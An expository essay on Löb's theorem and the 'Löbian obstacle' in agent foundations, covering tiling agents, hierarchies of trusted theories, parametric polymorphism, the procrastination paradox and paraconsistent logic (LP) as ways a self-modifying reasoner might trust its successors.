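# What weakening classical logic costs an agent that must reason about itself

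## Why a consistent reasoner cannot fully trust itself

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning. Suppose a program draws conclusions only by proof from fixed axioms. If the axioms are consistent and include some basic arithmetic, the program cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It cannot prove this about an exact copy either. This limit matters more in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies idealised reasoners, than it does in mathematics. An AI system may have to decide whether to build a helper, approve a successor or rewrite its own code, and those decisions depend on whether another reasoner's conclusions will be true.

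The problem is closely related to the ancient liar paradox, which logicians knew long before anyone connected it with machines. Logicians and agent-foundations researchers have proposed many solutions. Some alter classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, in which every sentence is either true or false (the law of excluded middle) and a contradiction entails every sentence (the principle of explosion). Others keep classical logic but give up something else, such as certainty or the ability to run on a computer. The drawbacks of each solution depend on which part of the underlying argument it rejects, so the argument has to come first.

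### Sentences about sentences

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, by which every natural number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency is a minimal requirement because an inconsistent system with classical rules proves every sentence in its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A system is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency.

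PA's sentences are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to make statements about PA itself. He assigned a number to each symbol and used a little number theory to encode any string of symbols as a single number, much as a computer file is one long binary number. Every formula and every proof therefore has a code. Because checking a proof is mechanical, arithmetic can express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". The arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a proof of A is written □A. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes this sentence from "PA proves A", and everything later depends on that distinction. "PA proves A" is a statement about PA made from outside it, while □A is a sentence inside PA, which PA may prove, refute, use as a premise or leave undecided.

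Coding also makes a kind of self-reference possible. By the diagonal lemma, for any property P that the system's language can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves D ↔ P("D"), where ↔ means "if and only if" and "D" stands for the code of D. A teaching page from McGill University, *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem*, explains the construction in English. It takes the template "the result of substituting x for 'x' in x has property P" and replaces x with the template's own quotation. The resulting sentence describes a substitution whose result is that same sentence.

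The arithmetical version runs the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets it out in full. Putting a number into a formula is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. Let B(x) be the formula "putting x into the formula with code x gives a sentence with property P". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, D holds exactly when putting k into the formula with code k gives a sentence with property P. But that formula is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So D holds exactly when D has property P, and the system can verify each step. The lemma gives only a provable equivalence between D and the statement that D has P, which is all the later proofs need. It doesn't show that the two mean the same thing, although people often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself"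 that it has P.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

A truth predicate is a formula True(x) meant to hold of exactly the codes of true sentences. The natural demand on it is the T-schema: True("A") ↔ A, for every sentence A. Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent classical system with enough arithmetic can meet this demand for its own language. Apply the diagonal lemma to the property of not being true, and the result is the liar sentence λ, for which the system proves

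λ ↔ ¬True("λ").

The T-schema for the same sentence gives True("λ") ↔ λ. Together with λ ↔ ¬True("λ"), this gives λ ↔ ¬λ. Assuming λ therefore yields ¬λ, which contradicts the assumption, so ¬λ holds outright. But ¬λ implies λ, so the system has proved a contradiction and, by explosion, every other sentence. Adding True as a primitive symbol instead of defining it does not help, because the diagonal lemma also applies to the enlarged language. Tarski's response was to define truth for one language only in a second, richer one.

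The derivation uses both the T-schema for λ and classical logic. Anyone who keeps one intact has to weaken the other, and the long dispute over the liar is largely about which to weaken.

Tarski's theorem limits how an agent can express trust in its own proofs. To state in one sentence that everything it proves is true, the agent needs a truth predicate. Without one, it must use the soundness schema, □A → A ("if A is provable in this system, then A"), which is a separate sentence for each A.

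### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

PA can define provability in PA, though it cannot define truth. Gödel applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability and obtained a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, because a proof of G would give it a proof of □G and, through the equivalence, a proof of ¬□G. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem only limits proof within the system itself, so other systems or ordinary mathematical argument may still establish PA's consistency.

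In symbols, the consistency of PA is ¬□(0 = 1). Since PA refutes 0 = 1, this amounts to the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, a single instance of the soundness schema. So PA does not prove the whole schema. Löb's theorem settles exactly which instances it does prove:

If a system S proves □A → A, then S already proves A.

If PA is sound, every instance of the schema is true, but PA proves only the trivial ones, those whose consequent it also proves. Löb showed this in answer to Leon Henkin, who had asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is unprovable, but Henkin's is provable because one half of its equivalence, □H → H, is an instance of the schema.

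The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. It rests on five assumptions.

- Self-reference. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L with L ↔ (□L → A).
- Necessitation. Whenever S proves a sentence B, S also proves □B.
- Distribution over implication. S proves □(B → C) → (□B → □C).
- Introspection. S proves □B → □□B, so that proofs are provably proofs. Necessitation is a fact about S that holds from outside, while introspection is a theorem inside S.
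- Propositional steps. These are modus ponens (from B and B → C, infer C), the chaining of implications, and contraction (from B → (B → C), infer B → C).

| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | hypothesis of the theorem |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | necessitation, on line 2 read left to right |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | distribution, on line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | distribution again, and chaining |
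| 6 | □L → □□L | introspection |
| 7 | □L → □A | lines 5 and 6, with contraction |
| 8 | □L → A | chaining lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | line 8, and line 2 read right to left |
| 10 | □L | necessitation, on line 9 |
| 11 | A | modus ponens, on lines 8 and 10 |

The steps up to line 7 don't use the hypothesis. They show that S proves that if L is provable, then so is A. The hypothesis then lets us replace "A is provable" with "A", which gives line 8. L is equivalent to line 8, so L is a theorem, and A follows. Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second theorem again, which says that a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

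Neither excluded middle nor explosion appears in the table. Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), identifies modus ponens and contraction as the two steps to suspect for anyone who wants the proof to fail, partly because replacing □ with True gives Curry's paradox, which proves any sentence. Once self-reference is available, the argument depends little on arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent believes" and finds that the standard logics of belief satisfy necessitation, distribution and introspection, so the theorem also applies to belief if the agent can entertain self-referential sentences.

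The agent could use a different definition of proof, such as the one J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936, under which a proof of A counts only if no proof of ¬A has a smaller code. If the system is consistent, this definition gives exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, and the system can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. This is possible because Rosser's predicate violates the assumptions in the list. Without distribution, for example, an agent that knows B and B → C are provable cannot infer that C is provable. An agent needs such inferences to reason about another agent's reasoning, so it gains little from a consistency proof that requires giving them up.

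### A helper with the same axioms

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It reasons in a system S, which is PA together with some axioms describing the dam, and it may open a gate only after proving Safe, the statement that opening the gate will keep the river within its banks. Searching for proofs is slow, so the program gets a helper that searches for proofs in S on faster hardware. The helper reports that it has found a proof of Safe. The program has read the helper's code and can prove that the helper reports only genuine proofs, so it concludes □Safe.

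The program still cannot open the gate, because its rule requires Safe. The missing step is □Safe → Safe, an instance of the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem S proves that instance only if it proves Safe. The program therefore cannot rely on a general principle and must find a proof of Safe, or at least read one. The example adapts one from Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, in which a machine M builds an assistant M′ and then cannot act on what the assistant reports. M must check the proof line by line, even though it already knows what the result will be.

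Reading the proof works when the proof is short, but Weaver points out that it may be astronomically long even though a short argument shows that it exists. A more serious problem arises when the helper is to act by itself. Suppose the program must decide tonight whether to hand over the gates for a month to a helper that will perform only acts it has proved safe. From the helper's code, the program can show that □Safe(a) holds for any act a the helper performs. It needs to show that Safe(a) holds, but it cannot read proofs the helper has not yet produced. It would need the soundness schema for every sentence of the form Safe(a). By Löb's theorem, S can prove every instance of that schema only if it proves every act safe, which a sound S cannot do because some acts are unsafe.

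In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents whose decision rule approves the construction of highly similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. They found that the straightforward way of building such agents runs into Löb's theorem, which prevents a proof-based agent from endorsing a successor that uses the same proof system. They called this the Löbian obstacle. Trust has a narrow meaning in this literature. A later essay, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, defines it as being able to "formally prove that the conclusions of the other agent's reasoning will be true". The other agent may be the same agent after it has changed its own code. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a more recent research project on tiling, treats self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

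The setting is artificial, since hardly any working system acts only on proof, but it is useful because it removes the usual reasons for distrust. The program has complete information about the helper's code, goals and axioms, and its designers can see from outside that S is sound. They could build that knowledge in by changing the rule so that a proof of □Safe also permits the act. Weaver considers this repair and shows that it resolves the problem with the helper's report but not other failures of trust. Trusting too freely is also dangerous, since an agent may put off a task for ever if each version of it relies on the next to do the work.

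### What an agent can give up

Every proposed escape drops one of the ingredients above, or changes the kind of answer that the agent is after.

| What the agent gives up | Proposal | Classical logic kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion, and often modus ponens | Paraconsistent logics, in which the liar sentence can be a glut, both true and false | No |
| Excluded middle | Theories in which the liar sentence is a gap, neither true nor false, and intuitionistic theories of what a reasoner may assert | No |
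| The full T-schema | Theories of truth that restrict the schema for sentences like the liar | Yes |
| Introspection | Logics in which an agent can believe A without believing that it believes A | Yes |
| Part of arithmetic | Systems that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product | Yes |
| Equal strength | Agents that trust only weaker reasoners | Yes |
| Certainty | Probabilities in place of truth, among them logical inductors, which price sentences as a market prices shares | Yes |
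| Computability | Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs which can consult the same device | Yes |
| Unbounded search | Programs that look only for proofs below a fixed length | Yes |

Most of the approaches in the table keep classical logic, which counts against treating Löb's theorem as a reason to abandon it. The two that change the logic also need more changes than their labels suggest. Dropping excluded middle is not enough, because the liar derivation and the eleven lines above still work without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the incompleteness theorems hold for intuitionistic systems too. Weaver, who works in intuitionistic logic, therefore also refuses to adopt "if A is assertible, then A" as an axiom. Dropping explosion stops the liar contradiction from implying every sentence, but Löb's proof never uses explosion. Priest describes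 paraconsistent arithmetics that can prove every instance of the soundness schema because modus ponens fails in them.

Bounded search, by contrast, does not evade Löb's theorem, because a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length. Programs can use this version to their advantage. Levine explains that two programs will cooperate if each searches for a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

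### Three yardsticks

A comparison of the proposals needs some common measures, and three will serve: deductive power, exploitability and computability.

Deductive power is how much the agent can still prove. The simplest measure is a list of lost theorems. A finer one is proof-theoretic strength, which logicians measure by how far beyond the ordinary numbers a theory can justify induction. Counting can continue past 0, 1, 2 and so on with the first infinite ordinal, ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω + ω, ω × ω and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can justify induction up to any given ordinal below ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that induction up to ε₀ proves PA consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot justify induction that far.

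The difference affects which statements about ordinary numbers an agent can prove. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, exponents included. Each step increases the base by 1 wherever it occurs, then subtracts 1 from the result. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, but for the one starting from 4, the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than a hundred million digits. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0, and PA cannot prove it. An agent whose logic or truth theory leaves it with a smaller ordinal loses theorems of this sort. Proving more theorems doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Priest's inconsistent arithmetics prove every truth of arithmetic but also some falsehoods, so the agent has to work out which theorems it may act on and by what rules.

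Exploitability is the degree to which an opponent who knows the agent's beliefs or code can make it lose. For an agent with numerical beliefs, the test is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept at its own prices but that together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent that has not computed the trillionth digit of π might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the digit is even, and 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is odd. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. Logical inductors pass a weaker test, in which efficient traders can profit at the agent's expense, but not without limit.

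The usual test for agents whose source code others can read is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A program that always defects is unexploitable, so this property means little unless we also consider what the program gains. Levine's example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with byte-for-byte copies of itself. It is also unexploitable, but it defects against a functionally identical program that is formatted differently.

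Programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate do better. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that these programs are never exploited, assuming that the proof system is sound. Whether an agent meets this standard therefore depends on its logic, because an agent whose system proves falsehoods about its opponent lacks this protection.

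Computability determines whether any machine could be the agent. A set is decidable if a program can answer, for every candidate, whether it belongs. The theorems of PA are not decidable. A program can list them, but no program can tell, for every sentence not yet listed, whether it will appear later. The theorems are limit computable, which means that a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to know when they have. For example, a program can guess whether PA proves a sentence by answering "no" until it finds a proof and "yes" from then on. Its guesses change at most once and end up correct, but it can never confirm a "no". The set of true sentences of arithmetic is not even limit computable, since no program's guesses settle on the right answer for every sentence. An agent that looks only for proofs below a fixed length faces a decidable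 problem, because its search always finishes, although it may have to try more strings of symbols than any physical computer could.

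## Keeping classical logic: trusting only weaker reasoners

An agent can respond to Löb's theorem by keeping its logic, its axioms and its rule of acting only on proof. It then approves a successor only if it can prove the successor's reasoning sound, which in the simplest case means the successor has weaker axioms. The drawbacks of this policy are the baseline for judging proposals that change the logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out the first version of the policy in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, and most later work starts from their decision rule.

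### Where the proof stops

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, restates the rule compactly. An agent that reasons in a system S takes an action a only if it has found a proof that a achieves its goal G:

S ⊢ a → G

Here ⊢ means "proves", and a also stands for the sentence that the agent performs the action. Suppose the action is to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Let b be any action the child might take. The parent reads the child's code and sees that the child acts only on proofs, so S proves

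b → □(b → G).

The parent needs b → G. As with the dam program, the missing step is an instance of the soundness schema, □(b → G) → (b → G), which S proves only if it already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to work out in advance the consequences of everything the child could do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" rules this out, because a parent that can predict all its child's choices gains little by building it.

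Comparing expected utilities instead of pursuing a fixed goal doesn't help. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default action and an untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes that action. To justify building a successor of the same design with the same theory, the agent needs the soundness schema for statements of this kind. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved the schema would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make that default the worst action available.

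The same paper applies the result to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on. The machine faces a second difficulty because it cannot prove its own proof system consistent. An inconsistent system might verify any policy, and by luck that could be the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would lead to the best policy, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better.

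### Four failures of trust

Weaver treats the dam program's inability to act on its helper's report as one of four related failures. Three come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and Weaver added the disjunctive case, in a formulation Cameron Freer suggested. The last column shows whether it helps to let the agent act on a proof of □A wherever it may act on a proof of A.

| Failure of trust | What S proves | What the agent cannot infer | Does the wider rule help? |
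|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | □A, from a helper's report | A | Yes |
| Reflective | □A, from a short argument that a very long proof exists | A | Yes |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, □A(n) | For every n, A(n) | No |
| Disjunctive | A or □A | A | No |

Goodstein's theorem gives a natural example of this failure of reflective coherence. PA proves that, for each starting number, PA has a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. But PA doesn't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because it can't show in general that what it proves is true.

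No choice of axioms removes this failure. Let A(g) be the statement that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Weaver shows that S can prove, by cases, that A(g) is provable in S for every g. If g codes no such proof, a finite check establishes this, so S proves A(g). If g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This second case uses explosion, which Löb's argument does not. A system that could pass from "every case is provable" to "every case is true" would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

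In the disjunctive case, the agent knows that either A is true or it has a proof of A. Proving either one would permit the action, but the agent has proved neither. Ignoring the provability symbol doesn't solve the problem, because PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", and deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

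A self-referential rule fares even worse. Suppose the dam program may open a gate whenever it proves OK(a), where

OK(a) ↔ Safe(a) or □OK(a).

This fails as a way to accept proofs of safety at any depth, because the right-hand side gives □OK(a) → OK(a). By Löb's theorem, the program then proves OK(a) for every action and opens every gate. Weaver's own remedy replaces truth with what a reasoner may assert, and classical logic with intuitionistic logic.

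### Handing down a weaker theory

A theory can prove a sufficiently weaker theory sound. Fallenstein and Soares start with T₀ = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the soundness schema for Tₙ. These theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a certain very large infinite set, exists. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven rewrites the successor uses T₀, and the argument cannot justify another rewrite.

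Each step down also loses theorems. If the hierarchy starts from PA instead of ZFC, T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem because it can pass from "PA proves each case" to "each case is true", but its successor, which uses PA itself, can't prove the theorem. An agent that starts at an infinite level still runs out of levels after finitely many successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. At level ω, for example, it can choose any finite level for its successor, however high, but it must choose one.

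The limit on the number of rewrites is less serious in practice than it sounds. A program can store its level as an ordinary decimal number, and an agent that starts at level 10¹⁰⁰ could approve a billion successors a second for more than 10⁸³ years. The more lasting problem is that no agent in the line can approve a successor whose axioms are as strong as its own. An agent can build faster successors with more memory, but if a successor found good reasons to adopt a new axiom, its parent could not endorse the change by proof. Fallenstein and Soares call the hierarchy unsatisfactory, though they think it may point towards something better.

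### Attempts to avoid the descent

If the theories are numbered in the other direction, so that each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, the sequence never runs out, but T₀ is inconsistent. The theories are identical except for their indices, so raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, so does T₁. By the soundness schema, T₀ also proves that if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since T₀ proves 0 ≠ 1, it proves its own consistency, and a theory like this that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

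Herreshoff found a way to block this shift. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each Tₙ now contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ only on the condition that ψ(n) holds. PA can verify ψ(n) for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next. But the shift needs ψ(n) for all n, which PA cannot prove because that would prove ZFC consistent. The resulting theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound. In T₀, assuming ψ(n) for all n lets the shift go through and gives a contradiction, so T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. Such an agent can be exploited by selling it a ticket that pays out when someone finds a contradiction in ZFC, which will never happen if ZFC is consistent.

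Parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised, avoids that false belief. It adds to a theory T a symbol κ for some unspecified natural number, along with the axioms

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in the enlarged theory. An agent may therefore use a theorem that its successor proves with the same axioms, but only after lowering κ by one. Suppose the goal is that the world stays safe for κ steps. The successor proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from then on. The parent infers safety for κ − 1 steps after the successor starts, and its own step makes up the total. If κ is 0, the goal asks for nothing.

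The theory is consistent if T is true of the ordinary numbers, by induction on the value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If they hold when κ is n, then φ(n) is true for every theorem φ(κ), so φ(κ − 1) is true when κ is n + 1, as the axioms require. The designers, reasoning from outside, can conclude that the line stays safe for any number of steps.

In a discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Nate Soares explains that these agents think they might be inconsistent after step κ but are indifferent to this, because their goals concern nothing later. The post proposed infinite values for κ so that an agent could prove that its line of successors continues forever. The proof was withdrawn because an infinite ordinal may have no immediate predecessor, so κ − 1 may not exist. The original method works only for goals that divide into separate time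 steps.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. The agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later version concludes the same, so none of them ever presses the button.

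An agent that uses plain ZFC doesn't make this mistake. It cannot trust its successor's proof, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what keeps a ZFC agent from procrastinating, and warn that a good solution must not bring the paradox back.

Yudkowsky presented the paradox in a note that appears in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), a list of work connected with a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A formal version needs no single theory that trusts itself. Let agent n reason in Tₙ, and suppose each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Agent n presses unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula for this behaviour:

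Press(n) ↔ Tₙ does not prove "for some k > n, Press(k)".

Tₙ can prove that a later agent presses the button by considering two cases for agent n + 1. If agent n + 1 presses it, then an agent after n presses it. If agent n + 1 does not, Tₙ₊₁ must prove that some still later agent does, and whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves can be taken as true in Tₙ. Tₙ therefore proves that an agent after n presses the button, so agent n does nothing. The same argument works for every n.

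The problem with these theories is worse than the agents' inaction suggests, because T₀ is omega-inconsistent. For each k, PA can check the proof that kept agent k from pressing, so T₀ proves that agent k does not press. But T₀ also proves that some agent does. It need not be inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because a single proof can use only finitely many of these theorems.

This reasoning illustrates a theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. The version proved here assumes that a program could list the theories, which is true of any series an AI system might use.

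A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA contains just the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but PA has other models. Suppose we add to PA a name c and the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. The lecture notes *Integers can be infinite* show that the resulting theory is consistent if PA is. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms, and c could then be any ordinary number those axioms don't rule out. Since every consistent theory has a model, some model of PA contains a "number" that counting from 0 never reaches. In any such model the extra numbers come after all the ordinary ones, as the notes *Tennenbaum's Theorem* assume throughout.

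The agents' theories are true only in structures like this, where the button is pressed at a step that comes after every ordinary step. Agents that live through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on would never see it pressed. Changing the kind of belief does not automatically avoid the paradox, since versions of it also affect a probabilistic theory of truth and reflective oracles.

### Does an agent need to trust itself in general?

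The paradox depends on having no deadline. If the button must be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 has no successor to rely on and presses it. The agent need not fix the deadline at the start. Soares notes that a stronger form of parametric polymorphism can express goals of the form "do this eventually, but choose a deadline later".

Goals about what must never happen are also easier to handle. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) reuses Herreshoff's condition ψ(n) in a weaker axiom. Each Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, these theories are true of the ordinary natural numbers, and each proves the next one consistent.

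If a computer could simulate the world, a proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is enough for an agent to accept any guarantee that something never happens from a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the world is never destroyed, but the world was destroyed at step t. The simulation up to step t can be carried out in PA, so PA would prove that the world was destroyed. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would prove a contradiction.

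Each theory in this series proves the next one consistent, which the next one cannot prove about itself. But the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the series has the same ordinal as PA. By this measure of deductive power, an agent far enough along the series loses nothing by handing over to its successor. It still lacks a general result about the series, because PA cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

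Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to discounted utility, in which later rewards get smaller weights and the weights have a finite sum. The claim that an action is at least as good as the default then becomes a "never" statement. It holds exactly when, for all times T and T′, the action's reward up to T plus all the weight remaining after T is at least the default's reward up to T′. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, each case is a finite calculation. Discounting also removes the reason to delay pressing the button. If pressing it at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, pressing it at step 0 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9.

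*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* concludes that procrastination is not a severe problem, because requiring a semicontinuous utility function is enough to prevent it. For a simple goal, this means any failure must show up after some finite time. "The world is never destroyed" meets this requirement, but "the button is eventually pressed" does not. The requirement is weaker than discounting, which makes the distant future hardly matter and which many people would not accept for the survival of civilisation. It still rules out open-ended goals, such as curing a disease at some point, unless the designers add a deadline or a penalty for delay.

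An agent could also avoid the need for trust by checking every proof itself. Fallenstein and Soares's design already does this with its suggester, which can be used however unreliable it is, because a fixed checker examines everything it proposes. This works as long as the checker stays in place and the proofs are short enough to read. It does not help the agent replace the checker, or move to a design spread over many computers in which no single part reviews everything.

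*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the demand for proof and counts one agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. It studies agents that maximise expected utility, calculated from the beliefs they held before observing anything. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, leaving no later decision to trust.

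An agent that makes each choice separately is closer to the original problem, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a green or a red button, forgets which it pressed, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. Demski and colleagues can show that this kind of agent does not want to modify itself if they assume there are no such traps, but they concede that its trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

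## Letting some sentences be both true and false

An agent that keeps classical logic cannot endorse its equals. Paraconsistent logicians instead keep the full T-schema and give up explosion, so that the liar's contradiction does not imply every sentence. If this worked for provability as well as for truth, an agent could assert that whatever its system proves is true and tolerate the contradictions that followed.

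### The Logic of Paradox

The best-known logic of this kind is LP, the Logic of Paradox, which Graham Priest proposed in 1979. It gives each sentence one of three values: t (true only), f (false only) or b (both). A sentence with the value b is called a glut. Negation swaps t and f but leaves b unchanged, because the negation of a sentence that is both true and false is also both. The values are ranked t, b, f from highest to lowest. "A and B" (A ∧ B) takes the lower of the two sentences' values, and "A or B" (A ∨ B) takes the higher. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", as it does in classical mathematics. Logicians call this the material conditional, and it is written A ⊃ B to distinguish it from other conditionals that behave differently.

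| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

A sentence is assertible if its value is t or b, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is assertible whenever all its premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that these tables are essentially those of earlier three-valued logics, in which the middle value meant "neither true nor false". LP differs in counting the middle value as assertible.

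The liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬True("λ"), has the value b. True("A") always has the same value as A, so True("λ") and its negation also have the value b. Every instance of the T-schema is then assertible, because a biconditional between two sentences with the same value never has the value f. We can assert both the liar and its negation, yet 0 = 1 keeps the value f. Explosion fails in the sixth row of the table, where A and ¬A are both assertible and B is not.

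LP keeps every classical tautology. If a compound sentence is f, it stays f when each b among its atomic sentences is changed to t. That change leaves only classical values, on which a tautology is never f, so a tautology is never f in LP either. LP gives up only rules of inference. Priest states in *In Contradiction* (2006) that adding a truth predicate of this kind to a consistent arithmetic creates no contradictions among purely arithmetical sentences. This result does not settle how much the enlarged theory can prove.

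### What the agent can no longer infer

| Rule | Values | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion: from A and ¬A, infer B | A = b, B = f | b, b | f |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from A ∨ B and ¬A, infer B | A = b, B = f | b, b | f |
| Modus ponens: from A and A ⊃ B, infer B | A = b, B = f | b, b | f |
| Chaining: from A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C, infer A ⊃ C | A = t, B = b, C = f | b, b | f |

The first three failures are connected. A entails A ∨ B. If disjunctive syllogism were valid, A ∨ B and ¬A would entail B, so a contradiction would again entail any sentence (explosion). Modus ponens for ⊃ is disjunctive syllogism in another notation, since A ⊃ B is ¬A ∨ B.

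Suppose the program at the dam has proved a ⊃ G, "if I do a, the goal is reached", and also a, "I do a". In LP it cannot conclude G. The most it can infer is

G ∨ (a ∧ ¬a),

which means that either the goal is reached or the program both does and does not do a. A person would dismiss the second possibility, but dismissing it is an application of disjunctive syllogism. Nor can the program add an assumption that a is not a glut. The obvious way to write that is ¬(a ∧ ¬a), which is a tautology and stays assertible even when a is a glut.

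A contradiction about the agent's own action is worse. If ¬a is assertible, so is a ⊃ G, for every goal G. An agent that acts on proofs of a ⊃ G could therefore prove that a achieves any goal just by proving that it won't do a. A classical agent is safe from this as long as its system is sound, because doing a would make its theorem ¬a false. A paraconsistent system lacks this safeguard because it may contain both a and ¬a.

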